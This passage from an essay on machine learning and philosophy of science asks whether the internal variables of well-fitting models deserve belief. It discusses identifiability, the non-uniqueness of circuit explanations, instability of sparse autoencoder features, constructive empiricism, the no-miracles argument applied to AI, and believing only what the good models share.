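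Differences of this kind also arise in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues trained an image classifier twice and got losses of 1.19 and 1.18. In one version's embeddings, trucks lay between cars and ships, while in the other's they lay between cars and horses. The similarity of the embeddings was 0.55. However, the probabilities from the two versions were not close, with a divergence of about 1.1. The embeddings also had only two dimensions. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks learned more similar embeddings.

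A stronger condition does guarantee similarity. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) proved in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that if two networks have nearly the same logits, including those for improbable answers, their embeddings are nearly related by a linear map. The KL divergence between the networks guarantees this only if it is extremely small. If both networks give every answer a probability of at least 0.001, the paper's bound on the squared distance between their logits is about 191,000 times the divergence, which is too loose to be useful in practice.

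The later study also tested what happens to human concepts when one network copies another. The teacher network correctly identified 91% of bird pictures, and a linear classifier could read an attribute such as crest colour from its embeddings 92% of the time. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities by KL divergence identified 93% of the birds, but the classifier found the right attribute only 6% of the time, barely better than guessing. For students trained to match the logits, the classifier was right 72% to 75% of the time. The KL-trained students also ended up further from the teacher in KL divergence than the logit-trained students, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the choice of measure. The attribute may also have survived in a form a linear classifier can't read.

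In practice, large networks may be more alike than these theorems require. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that more capable networks converge on similar representations, even when some learn from pictures and others from text (the Platonic Representation Hypothesis). *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that researchers don't agree on what the networks are converging to. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that similarity scores rise with network size partly by chance. After they corrected for this, larger networks still agreed more about which items are close neighbours, but the trend towards similar overall geometry largely disappeared. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed that trend,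 so whether overall geometry converges remains an open question. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that a set of language models was more alike before training (0.864 on one common measure) than after it (0.612), and attributes the remaining similarity to shared designs and data.

### Assumptions that the data do not certify

Even perfect agreement between networks would not show that they had found the right variables. Nelson and colleagues call a representation statistically identifiable if every training run produces the same one, up to a simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the variables that produced the data. They can prove near-agreement between runs with few assumptions about the world, but they need substantial assumptions to prove a match with the true variables. For example, every network of a certain design could learn u and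 v even if size and brightness had produced the pictures.

Data can refute some of these assumptions. If no weighted sums of the recordings are independent, either the voices were not independent or the mixing was not linear. But even if we find independent sums, a nonlinear mixture of other independent variables could have produced the same recordings. Data from the second environment also allow more than one explanation. Someone who thinks u and v are the real variables can say that the new environment made them correlated, which fits the data exactly as well as saying that z₁ became more variable. To reject the first explanation, we need a reason to think the real variables stay independent when conditions change.

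Interventions can supply better evidence, but the theorems assume that each intervention acts directly on a single hidden variable. A dial that changes a shape's size but not its brightness changes both u and v, while a dial that changes only u changes both size and brightness. Saying that a dial acts on one variable therefore already favours one choice of variables. Knowing how the dial works may justify that choice, but this knowledge comes from outside the pictures. Recovering the variables may not be enough either. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example in which a method identifies a causal model that does not correctly describe the effects of actions.

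Researchers can test some assumptions on systems whose hidden variables they know. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) does this with a small physical apparatus, though its data are suited to testing assumptions about the mixing (how the hidden variables produce the observations) rather than about causal structure. Nelson and colleagues point out that one earlier theorem relies on a condition that nobody can check without access to the true variables. Researchers could not check such a condition for the weather, because there is no agreed list of its true variables.

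The prospects are better where we already understand the process. Physicists know that a pendulum's position changes smoothly and that its velocity is the rate of that change, and this knowledge excludes most of the variables a network might otherwise learn. Scientists using the GRACE satellites likewise relied on outside knowledge to attribute monthly changes in gravity to water and ice. Where we know less, two networks with different inductive biases may learn different sets of variables, each correct if the assumptions behind it are true. Both sets remain possible until we learn something about the process that favours one set of assumptions.

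## Whether anything inside a well-fitting model should be believed

Some researchers look inside trained models to learn about the world, although nobody has shown that the models' variables are the right ones. This is called microscope AI, an idea from the researcher Chris Olah. People would train a model to predict something and then examine its internal structure for facts they had missed, instead of letting it make decisions.

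Biologists have begun to work this way. AMIR Lab's *AI as Biology's Digital Microscope* describes tracing circuits inside protein models to find the parts of a protein that matter for its function. Goodfire's *Life Sciences*, an account of the interpretability company's projects, reports that researchers found that a model for detecting Alzheimer's disease from blood samples relied mainly on the lengths of DNA fragments.

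If many other models detect the disease equally well, some of them may rely on something else. Even with a single model, the researchers may be wrong about how the network works, and the patterns it has learned may not hold in the world.

### From the network to an explanation of it

Researchers can observe a neural network far more completely than a cell or a planet, because they can read every weight, repeat any calculation and change any activation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether this access is enough to single out one explanation of what a network does.

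Their main example was XOR, a rule that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers 1 if exactly one of them is 1. We can build it from simpler logical steps in several ways, including:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

Both formulas always give the same answer but reach it through different intermediate steps. To explain a network that computes XOR, we have to say which steps it uses and which neurons carry them out.

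This can be ambiguous even in a network with two hidden neurons. Let p = σ(a + b) and q = σ(a + b − ½), where σ replaces negative numbers with 0. The output is 3p − 4q, and any value above ½ counts as 1.

| Inputs | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

We can read p as OR, since it is above zero whenever at least one input is 1, and q as AND, since it reaches 1.5 only when both are. The output is then "p but not q". We can also read p as AND, counting only the value 2 as "yes", and q as OR, counting any value above zero as "yes". The output is then "q but not p". Both readings fit every row of the table.

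An intervention can distinguish the two readings. Suppose we give the network the inputs 1 and 1 but reset p from 2 to 1, the value it has when only one input is 1. The output becomes 3 − 6 = −3, which counts as 0. This fits the first reading, because OR and AND are both still "yes". The second reading is wrong, because on that reading we have switched AND to "no" and left OR at "yes", so the output should have become 1.

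Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. In the first, they looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that still give every right answer when everything else is removed. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical steps that fitted the activations. In the second, they started with a formula, looked for neurons that could stand for its intermediate steps, and kept only the matches that passed every intervention of the kind just described.

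One XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each contained 85 perfect circuits, which had 535.8 readings each on average, or about 45,500 in all. The second search covered only two formulas and found 159 perfect matches between a formula's steps and the network's neurons, with at least one for each formula. An intervention settled the two-neuron example, but interventions did not settle which formula this network used or which neurons carried it out.

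As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. The medians exclude networks for which they found no explanation. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one in the second. The counts from the first search are lower bounds, because the researchers examined only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

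Training a network to compute several logical rules at once reduced the number of explanations for each rule, but beyond four rules the reduction was no longer statistically significant. Adding noise to the training examples made perfect circuits rarer but increased the total number of interpretations. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had the same problem, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

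Méloux and colleagues report that favouring sparsity, meaning circuits with fewer parts, was not enough to single out one explanation. They also question whether we should reject a completely different account of a network because it involves one more neuron.

Not all of these explanations conflict, however. A network may contain two circuits that can each compute XOR unaided, just as an aeroplane may be able to fly on either of two engines. Claims about what each circuit can do are then both true. They conflict only if someone also claims that the intact network gets its answer through one particular circuit, and running that circuit alone does not show this. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, in which an explanation must account for all of a network's internal states and give causal reasons for leaving any part out.

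XOR also has only four inputs, so an explanation has very little to fit. A network trained on a richer task might allow far fewer explanations, as the results for several rules suggest. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ from their small networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

Another possible reply is that we don't need a unique explanation. An engineer who wants only to predict or control a network can use any explanation that allows this. The reply is less helpful for microscope AI, where a biologist wants to know which intermediate quantities the network computes, because those quantities are the possible discoveries.

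### Dictionaries that change from run to run

In larger networks, researchers often look for these quantities with sparse autoencoders, which learn dictionaries with entries like the one for cyclones in GraphCast. A sparse autoencoder is itself a fitted model, so one network may have many equally good dictionaries.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights, then matched the entries of one dictionary to those of the other. In a dictionary of about 131,000 entries from the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% had a close match in the other. In a dictionary of about 33,000 entries from a much smaller model, Pythia 160M, 42% did. Even after nine runs on the smaller model, about 35% of one run's entries had no match in any other run.

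Some of the unmatched entries were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest counterpart in the other run was active on small groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the other autoencoder would not have found the country-name entry. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activations, not a complete list of the features the network uses.

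The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square", while one with nine can have an entry for each combination, such as "blue square". The larger dictionary then needs only one active entry per object instead of two. Since autoencoders are trained to use few active entries, a larger one may learn the combinations instead of the separate colours and shapes.

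Leask and colleagues found such combinations in GPT-2, an early language model. When they trained a second autoencoder on the entries of the first, an entry for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger dictionaries also contained entries for information that smaller ones had missed, so a smaller dictionary is not simply more basic. The researchers conclude that the choice of size is subjective and recommend choosing a size that suits the task.

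Later work suggests the instability is less serious than these figures imply. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 entries. They called an entry stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. Removing stable entries damaged GPT-2's predictions and the reconstruction of its activations much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable entries to compensate for their being active less often.

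The unstable entries from different runs still lay in much the same region of the activation space, but each run divided that region differently. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders nearly always recovered the other 80, but entries for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This resembles the case of a shape's size and brightness, where the data fixed the pair of variables only up to a rotation. A researcher could report the plane with some confidence, but not any particular direction in it.

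Several groups have tried to make dictionaries more consistent, for example by tying entries to actual data or by imposing an order on them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled entries from many runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and briefly trained a new autoencoder starting from them. It reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Barez and colleagues describe a more drastic method that retrains the language model together with its autoencoder and forces the entries to be at right angles to one another. This gives each activation pattern a unique description, but it also changes the network the researchers set out to study.

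A plausible description of an entry is weak evidence that the network learned anything. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. An automatic method still produced descriptions that scored well, but the share of stable entries fell sharply. Interventions provide better evidence. Intervening on GraphCast's cyclone entry showed that this direction affects the forecast, whether or not another autoencoder would have found it.

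### What accepting a model commits us to

A correct explanation of a network would still leave open whether the world works as the network does. Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, which he set out in 1980, allows people to use a theory without settling that question. In his view, science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning theories whose claims about observable things are all true. Accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate. A physicist can therefore use the theory of electrons while remaining agnostic about whether electrons exist.

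Van Fraassen calls something "observable" if people could detect it with their unaided senses from the right place. The moons of Jupiter qualify, because an astronaut could see them from nearby. Electrons and DNA fragments do not.

This distinction between observable and unobservable things differs from the one between a model's outputs and its internal structure, because parts of the internal structure can track observable things. Storms are observable, so a constructive empiricist could believe that GraphCast's cyclone entry tracks them, but would treat an entry that matched nothing observable as only a tool for calculating forecasts. Empirical adequacy is also far more demanding than a low loss, because it covers every observable event, past or future, not just cases that resemble the test set.

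Constructive empiricism fits well with the existence of many good models, since someone can use one without believing that its internal structure is uniquely right. But it would disappoint anyone who hoped to discover hidden causes with microscope AI.

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, is more hopeful, provided there is evidence from outside the model. She starts with the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin lie on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind.

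Schelling's model shows how segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, but not that it does. It took years for researchers to find even limited evidence that such preferences affect where people live. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to its subject "link uncertainty". Reducing this uncertainty makes the model more informative, whereas learning whether someone ran the model with coins or on a computer does not.

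Sullivan's example is Deep Patient, a network trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people. It predicted conditions such as schizophrenia more accurately than competing models, but its designers could not say in detail how. Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to using it to explain why a patient falls ill is a lack of evidence that the patterns it uses are connected with the disease. They could be mere proxies, like the snowy backgrounds that one image classifier used to tell wolves from dogs. She considers the network's opacity a lesser obstacle.

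If Sullivan is right, many of the differences that Méloux and colleagues counted don't matter for understanding the world, because they concern how a network carries out a calculation. But we can't look for evidence that a pattern is linked to a disease until we know roughly what the pattern is. If two equally accurate models rely on different patterns, each pattern needs its own evidence.

The Alzheimer's project then looked for such evidence. According to Goodfire, the researchers used their finding to build a simpler classifier that people can understand, and it also worked on an independent group of patients. This result would stand even if they had misread the original network, because they tested the simple classifier directly. A second model that relied on something else would not undermine it either, since a disease can have several markers. But the result does not explain why the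 fragments differ, or show that they play any part in causing the disease.

*Glyph* (2026) describes a method for finding interpretable concepts in models of clinical data. For models of radiology reports, the researchers could interpret 88.6% of the concepts they examined, and 76.6% and 86.7% of these interpretations held up at two other sites. The researchers expected high rates because the models learned from text that already describes clinical findings. These figures show that the descriptions of the concepts carry over to new patients, but they don't show whether the concepts correspond to causes of disease.

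Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, doubts that looking inside a network can ever be enough to show whether anything there should be believed. Scientists usually learn from a model by matching its parts to parts of the world, as when one coefficient in an equation stands for the effect of a drug. People who use a neural network generally skip this step and read off its predictions. If they examine its insides afterwards, Kieval argues, they are mainly explaining the network. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) is more generous, holding that these networks do represent their subjects, but as highly idealised models.

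Kieval allows that a network's design can give us some reason to trust what it has learned. AlphaFold 2's designers built in the rule that no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two combined. The distances between amino acids have to obey this rule. A network designed around knowledge of its subject is more likely to have learned something real about it than a general-purpose network that happens to predict well. But the design gives us only as much reason for trust as the knowledge behind it supports. The triangle rule excludes impossible proteins, but every possible account of how proteins fold is consistent with it.

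### Predictive success as evidence

Realists argue that the predictive success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not at least approximately true, and this argument does not depend on how a model was designed. Van Fraassen replied that success needs no such explanation, because scientists discard theories that fail. The philosopher Jarrett Leplin compared this to explaining why the Wimbledon finalists are so good by pointing out that weaker players were eliminated. The selection explains why the finalists as a group are good, but not what enables these particular players to win. Similarly, the fact that training reduced a network's loss does not explain what about the trained network makes its predictions accurate.

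Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, begin by repairing a flaw in the original argument. Suppose 90% of approximately true theories succeed and only 10% of the others do. A successful theory may still be false if true ones are rare. If one theory in 100 is approximately true, then only about 8% of the successful ones are:

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.08

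The repair, which comes from earlier philosophers, is to use the share of theories in a field that succeed, which we can find out by counting. Suppose it is 30%, and let t be the share of theories that are approximately true. Then

0.3 = 0.9t + 0.1(1 − t), so t = 0.25

and the share of successful theories that are approximately true is

(0.9 × 0.25) / 0.3 = 0.75

Rowbottom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI systems, replacing "approximately true theory" with "system that accurately represents its target". A network contains no sentences that could be true, but it could still be accurate, as a map can. Nobody has to intend its internal states to represent anything. On the leading naturalistic theories, brain states represent things without such intentions, and a network's states could too.

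They also argue that it doesn't matter if we can't find anything like a theory inside a network, because successful predictions always depend on much more than a theory. When Le Verrier predicted Neptune's position, he relied partly on the Titius–Bode law, a numerical pattern in the planets' distances from the sun that is not even approximately true in general. In their view, a prediction succeeds because the theory and the other assumptions behind it are accurate as a whole.

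Rowbottom and colleagues claim only that the two arguments "stand or fall together", not that either is sound. Even if both are sound, we could conclude that AlphaFold 2 represents proteins accurately, but not how it does so. That is a serious limitation for microscope AI, which depends on finding out which parts of a network to believe.

### The argument and the Rashomon set

A large Rashomon set makes it harder to trust what any one model in it implies about causes. If 1,000 networks predict a disease equally well but each implies a different account of its cause, at most one account is right. A network picked at random from the set therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of being right about the cause.

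The assumption that inaccurate systems rarely succeed fails. If 30% of networks in the field predict well and at most one in 1,000 of those is right about the cause, then networks that are wrong about it must succeed almost 30% of the time, so success is very weak evidence that a network is right.

Rowbottom and colleagues could reply that they claimed only that a successful system accurately represents what its task requires. The 1,000 networks may all do that. Similarly, the models (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both right about the combined effect of their two correlated variables but wrong about the effect of each variable. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits also represented the planets' positions well but the forces on them badly.

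This reply saves the argument by limiting its conclusion to what the successful models agree on. It also weakens the claim that the two arguments must be accepted or rejected together. Modellers can produce thousands of successful rivals, whereas most scientific theories have no known rival that does as well. A realist about science could therefore accept the original argument and reject the one about AI. Kyle Stanford would answer that scientific theories have just as many rivals but we haven't thought of them, in which case neither argument would support much belief.

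*Explaining AI's successes* (2026), a follow-up by the same philosophers, makes the weaker claim that predictive success supports the existence of "quasi-representations" inside a system, which would count as representations if they were about something. It uses GraphCast as its example and presents the argument as acceptable to both realists and anti-realists. That makes the argument easier to defend, but equally successful networks may contain different quasi-representations, so we can't use the argument to decide which of them to believe.

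### Believing what the good models share

A middle course is to believe only what all the good models have in common. Philosophers call similar views about science selective realism. John Worrall, for example, held that successful theories tend to be right about the structure of the world, even when they are wrong about what it consists of. The inference from shared features has two premises:

1. The true account is among the good models in the class we searched.
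2. Every good model in that class has a certain property.

It follows that the true account has the property too. When the property is reliance on a particular variable, Fisher and colleagues' model class reliance can establish the second premise. For the two correlated variables, the combined effect is about the same size in all the good models, so we may believe in an effect of that size and suspend judgement about how it divides between the variables.

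The first premise is much harder to establish, and without it, all the good models can give the same wrong answer. Suppose an analyst studying the same outcome, y = x₁ + x₂ + noise, has recorded only x₁. Because the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 0.99, the best coefficient for x₁ alone is 1.99. Every model whose loss is within 0.02 of the lowest has a coefficient between about 1.85 and 2.13. All these models imply that raising x₁ by one unit raises the outcome by about 2, but the true effect is 1. Collecting more data on x₁ and y would not reveal the mistake. If the analyst also records x₂, the coefficient of x₁ among the good models ranges much more widely, from about 0 to 2.

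What the good models have in common depends on the class of models we search. In the credit data that Rudin and colleagues analysed, an analyst who had fitted only logistic regression models might have concluded that the share of revolving credit used was indispensable, but an additive model did at least as well without relying on it.

The same is true of the features inside a network. Gerasimov and colleagues found that between 50% and 81% of dictionary entries were stable, depending on the type of autoencoder and its settings. The most stable type also reconstructed the activations less accurately than most of the others, so its greater stability does not show that it came closer to the truth. Runs that differ only in their random starting weights explore a small part of what researchers could have tried, so Barez and colleagues give more weight to findings that are consistent across different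 types of autoencoder.

Searching a wider class makes the first premise more plausible but leaves the models with less in common. If we allow every possible formula and every choice of internal variables, the good models will all share hardly any internal structure. If we measure fit by squared error, their predictions will still nearly agree, on average, for cases like those in the data. We would then believe even less than a constructive empiricist does, because an empirically adequate theory also has to be right about observable cases unlike any we have seen.

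To believe more than this, we need a reason to exclude some of the models that fit. An experiment that changes x₁ alone can provide one, because its result could rule out both (2, 0) and (0, 2), however well they predicted before. Knowledge of the subject can too, as it did when scientists attributed monthly changes in the Earth's gravity to water and ice.
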